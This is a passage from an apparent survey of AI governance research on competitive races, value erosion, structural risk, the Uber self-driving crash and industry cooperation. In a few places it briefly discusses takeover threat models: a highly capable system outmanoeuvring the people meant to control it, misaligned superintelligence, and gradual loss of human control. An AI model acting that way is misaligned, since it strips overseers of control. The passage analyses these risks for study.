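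In this case competition moves decisions from people to machines, as it does at the banks that cannot bring back their loan officers. Even if the machines worked properly and gave each side the speed it wanted, the two sides could be unable to limit the war. But Scharre was describing control over fighting, not over society as a whole. He feared escalation and saw "no need to fear a robot uprising".

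### Military competition in 2026

Official American policy now uses the language that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about. The US government's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race and calls winning it imperative. An article in Lawfare objects that most readers take a race to have a finish line. It argues that American superiority in AI brings some benefit, but that the government should still weigh the costs and benefits of regulation as it does for other technologies.

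Scharre's spending argument still holds. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and called the US–China contest an "adoption competition". People still controlled most drones remotely, but he thought competitive pressure might force militaries to hand control to machines. He expected adoption to be fastest and most dangerous in cyberwarfare, where attacks already move at machine speed. He was also deeply concerned about automation in the command of nuclear weapons, which must always work when a leader authorises their use and never otherwise.

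In an essay collection from the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman shows how domestic pressures can drive states into competition as much as any real geopolitical need. Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes spending that results from domestic forces, so it would not cover such a contest, however much it cost. The contest could still make governments careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

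## Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance

In August 2018, a few months after the warnings from Danzig and from Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Dafoe published a 53-page research agenda. It consists largely of questions that researchers would need to answer before governments and companies could respond well. Its subject is AI governance, the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. Dafoe distinguishes this from AI safety, which deals with the technical side of building AI rather than the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

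Dafoe compared the field to planning a new city. Planners need to know the price and strength of steel, and AI researchers need to know what AI could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make safe. Planners also have to deal with developers, residents and businesses that want different things, and then agree on a master plan. AI researchers likewise have to study the politics of firms and governments, and work out what these would build together if they could cooperate. He thought researchers had done the least work on this last task.

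In the preface, Dafoe explained that he concentrated on extreme risks partly because his readers cared most about them, and that this did not necessarily mean the risks were likely. He did think they could become urgent. In one of his scenarios, a leading laboratory realises that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research within 6 to 24 months, but nobody yet knows how to build such a system safely or what rules should apply to it.

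### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe named four sources of catastrophic risk. One is robust totalitarianism, meaning a tyranny that is very hard to overthrow. Lie detection, cheap surveillance and large-scale persuasion could help a government find and break up its opponents. Dictators have long needed soldiers willing to carry out repression, and autonomous weapons could remove that check.

Another risk is war between great powers, possibly nuclear. If AI gave a state a large advantage in striking first, or looked likely to shift power towards a rival, that state might start a war to avoid a worse position later. AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage.

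The third source is a superhuman AI system whose aims do not fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss. Dafoe thought this risk was likely to be much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety measures probably take a lot of time and resources. He cited the 2013 race model in support, though that model does not specify the kind of disaster.

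The fourth source is competition itself, which Dafoe called "systematic value erosion". Each actor repeatedly has to choose between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to keep its power and wealth. He thought this could happen "even if we escape" the other three.

### Value erosion

Suppose an insurer values its customers' privacy and has an AI system that does exactly what it asks. Its rivals let their systems read customers' messages, which helps them estimate risks and offer lower prices to the safest customers. The insurer can do the same or lose business. If it does, it gives up some of that privacy even though no system has malfunctioned. Once every insurer reads messages, none has an advantage, and they may next face a choice about whether to give up something else they value.

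This is the same problem the hockey players had, but with privacy instead of helmets. An insurer could refuse to take part, but it might not stay in business. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a group with an advantage eventually puts pressure on all the others, which must adopt the same methods or lose their resources to it.

The agenda thus describes two kinds of race, which call for different remedies. A race to build the first superhuman system might end when somebody wins, and an extra year for safety work could make the result much safer. Value erosion depends on continuing competition, so an extra year of safety work would not prevent it. Intent alignment would not prevent it either, since an obedient system helps its owner compete.

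Whether value erosion is also a loss of control depends on what people give up. The insurer's managers still make the decisions, although competition leaves them fewer options. If competitors give up slow human decision-making, as the banks that cannot bring back their loan officers did, value erosion becomes a gradual loss of control. Dafoe did not draw this conclusion in the agenda. He did write that AI could make human oversight less valuable as systems became more intelligent at particular tasks, but in a discussion of systems that behave in unintended ways.

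The fourth risk, value erosion, is the main evidence that work from this period covered more than accidents. But Dafoe gives it a single sentence, compared with a nine-page section on the safety of AI systems, and does not return to it by name. A later list of vulnerabilities that advanced AI might create includes extreme inequality, tyranny, nuclear conflict, dangerous technologies and poorly controlled AI, but not value erosion.

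The idea of value erosion appears more often than the term. Dafoe warns in the agenda's abstract of a race that "sacrifices safety and other values", and he later gives transparency, accountability and democracy as examples of what competitors might trade away. He also describes countries competing to attract capital by cutting taxes and neglecting welfare, which is an example of value erosion, and asks whether they could escape it by negotiating a global tax system. In 2018 he was therefore worried about more than accidents, but had not yet developed this broader worry into a line of research.

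### What makes competitors too hasty

Dafoe worried in particular about the moment of deployment. He thought a high degree of caution before deploying a powerful system might be close to both necessary and sufficient for safety. But a technology race is defined by large gains from being ahead, and competitors will choose too little caution when the first to deploy gains a great deal.

Governments may be unable to stay out of such a race even if they want to. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence already knew about Soviet progress. President Eisenhower's administration did not want a space race and tried to persuade the public that the satellite was unimportant. But within months, Sputnik had changed American technology policy and led to the creation of the research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe thought the nearest equivalent for AI so far was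 AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players of the board game Go, though mostly for people in countries where Go is highly esteemed, such as China, Japan and South Korea.

The harm a race does depends partly on what Dafoe calls the safety production function, which relates the resources developers put in to the safety they get out. The inputs include money, talent, computing power, time for evaluation, limits on what the finished system can do, and institutions in which people can report risks. Researchers would need to know at what stage of development each input matters, because work that has to wait until a system is nearly finished is the easiest to cut in a close race.

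The function describes the trade-off between safety and performance. If developers can make their systems much safer by giving up a little performance, and a small lead in performance brings little extra wealth or power, ordinary institutions may be enough. If safety requires giving up a lot of performance, or a small lead brings much more wealth or power, the problem is much harder and may need more extreme solutions.

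Dafoe sorted existing opinions by how much safety would add to the cost of developing the system. At 1 to 10 per cent, developers could reliably prevent catastrophe with modest effort. Above 100 per cent, building a safe superintelligence would be like landing on the moon without a single test launch. He also listed the view that nobody knows how much safety would cost.

Between 10 and 100 per cent, the outcome depends on people's incentives, and he described four opinions about these:

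- Companies already have enough reason to be careful, just as they do not want their bridges to fall down.
- They will have enough reason after a few accidents have led to lawsuits, regulation and pressure from customers.
- Their incentives will never be quite right, but humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons.
- Profit, power, overconfidence and disagreement about what is safe will prevent developers from taking the necessary time.

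Dafoe noted that the second opinion assumes recoverable accidents will probably come before an unrecoverable one. He thought the last opinion most plausible if reckless development gave no such warning, and if a couple of years of work on the finished system would turn a nearly impossible problem into an easy one.

If safety precautions affect only how long a project takes, then on a two-year project a 5 per cent increase adds about five weeks, a 50 per cent increase adds a year, and a 150 per cent increase adds three years. In five of the six Cold War contests that Bostrom examined, the leader could have taken five weeks longer and still finished first, but in only three could it have taken an extra year. Racing therefore matters most in the middle of Dafoe's range. At the low end, most leaders can take the precautions and stay ahead, and at the high end even a developer with no rivals might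 give up or proceed without them.

### Accidents and systemic risks

Dafoe wrote that most early thinking about AI safety was about accident risks, which he defined as undesired outcomes from a particular, intentionally designed AI system. An accident can happen because a system is "too dumb", as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users to make offensive statements, or because it is "too clever". In one case of the second kind, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady oscillation, but the resulting circuit worked as a radio receiver and picked up the signals of nearby computers. A much more capable system that found an unintended solution of this kind could outmanoeuvre the people supposed to control it, and even a takeover would be an accident by Dafoe's definition.

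Dafoe contrasted accidents with systemic risks, which he thought researchers had relatively neglected. Systemic risks come from many agents competing and cooperating, and new forms of AI may make them worse. The resulting harm can be a familiar one. His example is an inadvertent nuclear war that involves no misuse and no faulty AI, but happens because AI changes the military balance faster than states can develop the understanding, norms and institutions to cope. He and Remco Zwetsloot developed this idea in 2019, calling it structural risk.

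The boundary between accidents and systemic risk is less clear than these definitions suggest. Dafoe counts the 2010 "flash crash" as an accident. Automated trading programs made 20,000 erroneous trades, and US financial markets lost a trillion dollars in value. But the crash involved many programs interacting, so it fits his definition of systemic risk at least as well. Value erosion also fits that definition, since it needs competitors but no defective machine, though Dafoe does not make this connection in the agenda.

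### Is a close race more dangerous?

Both the 2013 model and Bostrom's account of the leader's margin suggest that a race is more dangerous when the leader has a smaller lead. Dafoe thought this plausible and important but asked whether it was robust. Bostrom's main argument against openness, among other things, depends on the answer.

In a footnote, Dafoe cited a model by Johannes Hörner as an example of a race that is most intense when the competitors are far apart. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner 2004) makes the milder claim that competition is not generally most intense when the competitors are closest. In the model, two firms innovate repeatedly, and their success depends partly on effort and partly on chance. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to secure a lasting lead, and a firm that is behind invests to catch up and to avoid falling hopelessly far back.

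Experiments give some support to the more familiar view. In *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2008) had people compete in research races with no fixed end, and investment was highest when rivals were close. In another experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. But these experiments did not measure safety, and a competitor that has stopped working harder can still skip its tests.

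Dafoe returned to the question in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which presents a model where a close race can be more or less dangerous than an uneven one. Two states compete to be first to gain a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level after each period. In every period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. The most advanced version it can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster, because the state understands it less well than a simpler one. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity, and a disaster costs both states 1.

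In one of their examples, a state at level 1 has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys its best version. If it also has a 3 per cent chance of winning, and nothing happens the rest of the time, then reaching level 2 would let it build something equally powerful with only a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 13 per cent chance of winning. Catching up therefore gives it a much safer way to compete.

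When the first gamble ends the race, it ends it in disaster 11 times out of 14, for an average loss of about 0.79. A state that expects to lose anyway compares this loss with its enmity, e, so it prefers to gamble at an enmity of 0.9 and to wait and perhaps lose at 0.5.

Two states that are both at level 2 need less provocation. If both wait until one has mastered the technology, each expects to lose e/2 on average. Let p be the chance that deploying the simpler version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and let δ be the chance that it causes a disaster. Deploying it avoids an average loss of pe/2 and adds an expected loss of δ, so a state gains by deploying when

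pe > 2δ.

In the example, p is 0.14 and δ is 0.01, so an enmity above about 0.14 is enough.

Suppose the model uses these numbers and knowledge advances slowly, as in the original example. When enmity is high, at 0.9, the overall risk of disaster is about 41 per cent if one state is behind and about 7 per cent if both are at level 2. When enmity is 0.5, the weaker state waits and the risk is just under 7 per cent in both cases, though very slightly higher in the close race. Stafford and colleagues proved the general pattern for a range of settings. Nobody takes a risk when pe is at or below 2δ. The close race is riskier when pe is between 2δ and a higher threshold, and the uneven race is riskier above that threshold.

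They compared the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning without cheating, and those far behind give up. A runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner. In the 2013 model, two teams that know they are equal take no precautions. The results differ because teams in that model cannot wait, and because what they know about the technology does not make it safer to use.

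The answer also depends on how a race ends. In the 2022 model, a state can win while the two are level. If a race ended only when one side fell so far behind that it gave up, Stafford and colleagues expected it to look more like Hörner's, with corner-cutting highest around when the weaker side was about to drop out.

A second result is that making the most powerful version somewhat safer can make a disaster more likely, because states may then deploy it instead of waiting or using a simpler one. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, states always deployed their most powerful version if its disaster risk was below about 17 per cent, but held back if the risk was above about 20 per cent. Research that reduced the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely. Reducing it much further would help, because states already deploying that version could not respond by taking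 more risks.

Stafford and colleagues thought reducing enmity might work better than having outsiders help the weaker state catch up or help the leader pull away, since lower enmity never made the race more dangerous in their model.

### When states might cooperate

A state that finds racing dangerous can stop safely only if its rivals stop too. Dafoe conjectured that six conditions would make an international agreement on AI more likely, and judged how well AI met them.

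| Condition | Outlook for AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| The parties see a strong interest in agreeing | Possibly good, if they come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human existence |
| They already trust each other | Fairly good, since China and the West cooperated more than rivals in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Poor |
| Anyone can check compliance easily and quickly | Poor, though new technical methods might help |
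| A party that keeps its promise risks little if another breaks it | Poor, though new technical methods might help |
| The parties have little other reason to cheat | Poor |

A state risks little from a rival's cheating if the rival would need a long time to turn it into an advantage, or if defence is easier than attack. Neither condition is likely to hold for AI if a new capability can arrive suddenly and spread quickly as software.

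Checking compliance is difficult because inspectors might learn the secrets that make a system powerful. Dafoe asked whether engineers could separate a system's objectives from its capabilities, so that inspectors could examine the objectives without learning much about the capabilities. The answer depends on how AI safety works, which is one reason he wanted technical and political researchers to work together.

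Later events gave little support to Dafoe's hopes for trust. *Safety Not Guaranteed* opens with great powers entering an era of heightened competition, and Stafford and colleagues describe the United States tightening limits on semiconductor exports to China in 2022.

Even rivals who distrust each other might sometimes make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one in which the leader shares some discoveries and, in return, the weaker side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The deal needs no outside authority to enforce it. When the rewards for leading are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

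### Four kinds of international body

Dafoe expected cooperation to begin with norms, or shared understandings of what is unacceptable. States might then sign limited treaties and eventually set up institutions. Treaties are harder to agree on than norms, which can arise without formal consent, but they can specify what everyone must do, while norms are crude.

Dafoe described four models for an institution, each more powerful than the last. The weakest is an agency that sets safety standards. He thought this was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, because states cannot obey or enforce a rule until they know what counts as compliance. A stronger body, like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also inspect, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. A still stronger one could enforce its rulings itself.

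The strongest body would develop the dangerous technology itself and have a monopoly on it. Dafoe took this model from the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to remove nuclear materials from national control. The proposal failed, and he asked what could persuade great powers to give up that much control over AI.

Such a body could also lead to tyranny, one of the dangers it was meant to prevent. To stop every competitor, it might need extensive surveillance and highly concentrated power, and a tyrant who captured it would be very hard to remove. Dafoe acknowledged this tension between security and autonomy and wanted researchers to look for the least intrusive arrangement that would work.

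The models would also affect value erosion differently. A safety standard limits only how far competitors can cut safety precautions, so they could still sacrifice privacy, equality or human decision-making unless other agreements covered those. A monopoly would end competition over the technology it controlled, but everyone would then depend on the values of whoever ran it.

### The 2020 restatement

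Dafoe's September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* gave value erosion its own heading. He presented it as a general form of the race to the bottom on safety, since intense competition can also push people to give up any other human value for performance. He suggested privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly as current examples of what global economic competition might be eroding.

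The other risks from 2018 reappear, arranged differently. Nuclear instability and shifts of power that might lead to war each have their own heading, while totalitarianism now shares one with inequality and job losses. Dafoe also added the danger that manipulation and polarisation could leave democracies unable to deliberate well enough to manage AI. Misaligned superintelligence remains, but as one of three ways of looking at the future. In the second, many different AI systems, companies and services interact, and no single machine dominates. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose ordinary uses change economies and armies. Dafoe thought people worried about human extinction often favoured the first because it describes a concrete way to lose all power, and he wanted them to study the other two as well.

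A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay more for safe cars and baby products. On this view, competition would produce too little AI safety only because AI can harm third parties. Dafoe replied that by "safety" he meant the part that does not help a competitor win, which competition neglects. He also argued that competitors can do too much to win even when they risk only themselves, because whatever raises one competitor's chance of winning lowers another's.

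The essay also gives reason to expect less practical use from the agenda's plans for international control. Dafoe called such control one of the most important problems in the field, but predicted that any plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail. In 1945 and 1946, the attempt to control nuclear weapons depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have planned for. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of governance research came from things other than its written results, such as training experts who would be ready to help when a decision came.

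The essay is indirect evidence of what he thought in 2018, because he may have worked out the wider argument afterwards. But he linked value erosion to work by Bostrom from 2004, so the idea was in the field well before 2018. He also went further than he had in the agenda, writing that competition could eventually favour countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values. If AI systems outcompeted people in this way, people could lose control of the future without any system malfunctioning.

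## Zwetsloot and Dafoe on structural risk, 2019

In a 2019 *Lawfare* essay on structural risk, Dafoe and Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student at Yale, further developed the agenda's idea of systemic risk. Governments had by then adopted nearly 20 national plans for AI. Analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe found this division useful but thought it left out a great deal.

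### The last step of a causal chain

People who study accidents or misuse focus on the last step before the harm, where a system behaved in an unintended way or a person misused it. They therefore tend to recommend measures that act at that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for offenders. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that the chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

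Like Danzig, Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to the railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise completely or not at all. The railways worked as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how much the railways contributed to the war, so the example illustrates the idea of structural risk but doesn't prove it.

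Zwetsloot and Dafoe identified structural risks by imagining that one agent behaved differently. If a malicious user loses access to a system, or an engineer becomes more careful, harm may become much less likely. But they thought that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would hardly change the level of risk. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

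The 2013 race model shows how the test works and where it is vague. With two teams, no information, μ = 1 and full enmity, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Suppose one team switches to full safety and the other stays at 0.5. The careful team now wins only one race in eight, so the risk falls only slightly, from 50 to about 44 per cent. By the test, the danger is structural. But if the other team sees the change and responds optimally, it raises its own safety to about 0.82, because it can now win without giving up as much safety. The risk then falls to about 12 per cent. The result of the test here depends on whether the other team can react, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not specify.

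### How AI and its environment affect each other

AI can change people's environment and incentives in ways that push even competent, well-meaning decision-makers towards risky choices.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state analyse surveillance data and find missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. A rival that feared losing these weapons would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A resulting war might involve no AI weapons, but AI would still have made it more likely. They did not claim to know how plausible this scenario was.

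Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw a similar danger in cyber operations. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into one another's networks before a crisis begins. In the economy, AI could favour very large companies, replace workers, and make personal data easier to collect and sell. All of this could happen without an accident or obvious misuse.

The environment also affects how people build and use AI, and a race to the bottom on safety is mainly an example of this effect. If a developer cuts its testing to keep up with a rival and its system then fails, the failure is still an accident, but competition helps explain why it was likely.

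AI could also intensify the competition that makes it unsafe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to ask whether a technology makes competition more winner-takes-all, and whether it creates new trade-offs between safety and performance. These questions correspond roughly to e and μ in the 2013 model, which treats both as fixed. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, which took up the structural approach later in 2019, classes the AI race itself as a systemic risk.

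### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brakes off because they feared that an overly sensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

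The essay's account of the brakes matched what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had released by then. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported the agency's preliminary finding that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact but did not slow down because its built-in emergency braking was disabled. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the essay.

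According to the final report, the car's perception did fail. The system detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified it as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent a collision by braking within its permitted limits.

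The car had two emergency braking systems, which the essay does not distinguish. Uber's system waited one second before braking hard, in case the emergency was a false alarm or the human operator took over. If it could no longer avoid a crash after that second, it sounded an alert and gradually slowed the car. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had installed a separate system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, this system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

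Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore probably right that the brake could have saved Herzberg if it had not been disabled. But Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB technical reasons for disabling it. Their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

The evidence about pressure comes from an investigation by Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own. They said they were doing this because sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed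 out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. There is good evidence that the engineers were under pressure, but the essay infers that this is why they disabled the brakes and presents the inference as fact.

Uber's decision to remove the second operator is a clearer example of the trade-off. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried one person to watch the road and another to record problems. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. On the night of the crash, the only operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight, but none of its 19 findings mentions competitors.

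If one person had behaved differently, this crash would probably have been avoided or less severe. But over the previous 11 months, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, although it rarely checked the videos. The NTSB also noted that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for failures. Replacing one operator would therefore have barely changed the risk of a similar crash.

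The result of the test is different if the agent is the company. Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had brought back the second operator, removed the one-second delay and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It had also reduced its top testing speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. One company could make its own testing much safer without waiting for its rivals, though its tests became slower and more expensive.

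Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulation and legal liability could make every company accept such costs, if regulators had enough money and expertise. The final report supports their view that rules are needed. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing cars with an operator inside, and federal safety self-assessments were voluntary. The NTSB recommended making both the applications and the self-assessments compulsory.

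### Bob Work's condition for autonomous weapons

No common authority can impose such rules on states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the problem with a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. Work thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

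Breaking Defense (2017) reported the limits Work had in mind. People would give a weapon a list of, say, five targets in order of priority. If it could not find the last one, it would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself rather than choose another. Breaking Defense objected that such limits put a country at a disadvantage against adversaries that do not accept them.

Work's position resembles that of the conditionally safe developers in Han and colleagues' model, which take precautions until a rival stops doing so. If two governments hold this position and trust each other, neither has a reason to adopt autonomous weapons first. But outsiders cannot easily tell how autonomous a weapon is. A government that wrongly believes its rival has adopted autonomous weapons may adopt them too. It may also start developing them early in case it needs them, which gives the rival reason to suspect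 the same. The remark is therefore better evidence that restraint depends on what governments expect of each other than that autonomous weapons are inevitable.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought an international agreement would need a shared definition of the problem, consensus on what limits to set, the technical ability to monitor them, and the political ability to punish violations. They pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as evidence that countries had sometimes managed this, at least for a while.

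### A separate kind of risk or a common cause?

Other writers soon treated structural risk as a third category alongside accidents and misuse, and Askell and colleagues used the term later in 2019. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone argued that structure is primarily a perspective people can apply to any risk. On this view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how far changing them would reduce it, but not what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. They described the Uber crash as an accident with structural causes. Similarly, if pressure to publish leads researchers to release a language model and others use it to spread misinformation, the result is misuse with structural causes.

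In a comment on their post, the AI researcher David Krueger objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers probably realised that their decision would make the car less safe. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, had similarly written in a statement attached to the final report that the crash "was not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable.

Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) extended the objection to AI catastrophes in general. Krueger thought that "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Krueger thought the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change.

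Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful, even though incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish catastrophes that an AI's makers intended from those they did not, because newcomers often assume that warnings are about the intended kind. But he agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. For example, in a war between two countries with advanced AI, everyone might die in the crossfire even though both sides' systems did what their generals wanted.

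Much of this disagreement is about blame, for which the law has more precise terms, such as recklessness, when someone knows about a risk, and negligence, when they should have known. Clarke, replying to Krueger, focused instead on causes. Things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in combination, so Clarke saw little value in sorting risks by their main cause. This is a sensible way to treat racing. A developer that skips tests to keep up with a rival may be negligent, and any resulting failure is an accident, but a regulator that wants to prevent the next one also has to deal with the competition.

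The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) placed competitive dynamics among the most severe risks. For most risks, they assigned primary responsibility to AI developers and to governments and other rule-making bodies. The study concludes that, without outside constraints, those most responsible have structural reasons not to act. It is therefore consistent to blame developers and still explain their behavior structurally.

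### Room for a loss of control

The worst outcome in the 2019 essay is nuclear war, and the others include cyber conflict, monopoly, unemployment, loss of privacy and fatal accidents. Competition makes developers and armed forces accept more accident risk, and it can also push states to strike first. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that much of the harm would remain even if every AI system worked as intended.

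Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not describe people losing control to AI systems, whether suddenly or gradually. Work's remark comes closest, since a military that has to fight at machine speed must leave decisions to machines, but they use it to discuss accidents. The example of the banks that cannot bring back their loan officers would meet their test for structural risk, because one bank changing its policy would make little difference.

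Clarke and Whittlestone added a similar case, in which competent people without bad intentions gradually hand over control to increasingly advanced AI systems because they see no other way to remain economically and militarily competitive. They counted this as neither an accident nor misuse. However, they took the case from stories about AI alignment failures, so not all of the systems in it have the aims people intended.

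*How are AI agents used?* (2026) considers structural risks from using AI agents on a large scale in place of human operators, and describes them as mostly theoretical so far.

Dafoe also co-authored a later version of the test. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind planned to prevent severe harm from AI. They replaced accidents with two areas of risk: misalignment, in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and mistakes, in which it does not know that it will cause harm. They kept misuse and structural risks as the other two areas, and noted that a single case could belong to several. They left structural risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily provide.

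They defined structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that no single correction to a person's conduct, a system's alignment or its safety controls would have prevented. The Uber crash would probably not qualify, since an attentive operator could have prevented it. Including alignment makes this test more like asking whether harm would remain if every system worked as intended, but the two tests still differ. If a thousand companies use misaligned systems, correcting one may achieve little, while correcting all of them could remove the danger. At the banks, every system already does what its owner asks, so there is no misalignment to correct.

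## Askell, Brundage and Hadfield on cooperation between companies, 2019

In July 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing at OpenAI, asked why competing AI companies might spend too little on precautions and what would help them spend more. Uber made its road tests safer after the 2018 crash without waiting for its rivals, but a company in a close race may feel unable to do that alone.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call AI development responsible if most people would tolerate the remaining risk of harm and accept the evidence behind the risk estimate. This requires preventing accidents, guarding systems against misuse, and studying their effects on society before release. This work takes time and money, and it can make a product worse, as when a developer limits the speed of a self-driving car. Sometimes it means giving up a product, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine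 civil liberties.

### Why the usual incentives are weak for AI

In most industries, companies have three outside incentives to make safe products. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, or pay less for them. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes. Regulators can set standards and fine companies that miss them. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker for AI companies.

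Customers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, just as airline passengers cannot inspect a plane's software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if a failure may be catastrophic. The companies may not know how safe their systems are either, because neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company will skip precautions that it would have paid for if it had understood the risk.

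Many of the people at risk are not customers. Courts buy software that assesses defendants before trial, but its biases mostly harm the defendants. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters.

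Regulation could fill these gaps, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. A company that suddenly got many years ahead could also gain a huge advantage before customers, courts or regulators had time to react. Askell and colleagues thought that in that case, measures that apply before release, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might work better than penalties afterwards.

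For most of their argument, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that describing companies this way could encourage them to behave accordingly.

### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

A company that was certain to be first would invest in safety as far as these incentives rewarded it. If it had rivals, it would invest less, because safety work would also slow it down in the race. Askell and colleagues thought companies could keep reducing this investment until winning was barely worthwhile. The winner might even release a system it thought was worse than no system at all, only because a rival's would be worse still. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues later derived a similar result in their model.

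Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts, customers and the industry's own rules make companies bear more of the consequences of an unsafe drug. These pressures raise the "bottom" to a level of safety that regulators and customers generally accept.

The pharmaceutical example suggests that AI companies are under more pressure to cut corners because their industry is new, and that good rules could change this. Drug regulators can require clinical trials before a drug is sold, but in 2019 nobody had a comparable test for complex AI systems. The example therefore shows what regulation can achieve once people know how to measure safety.

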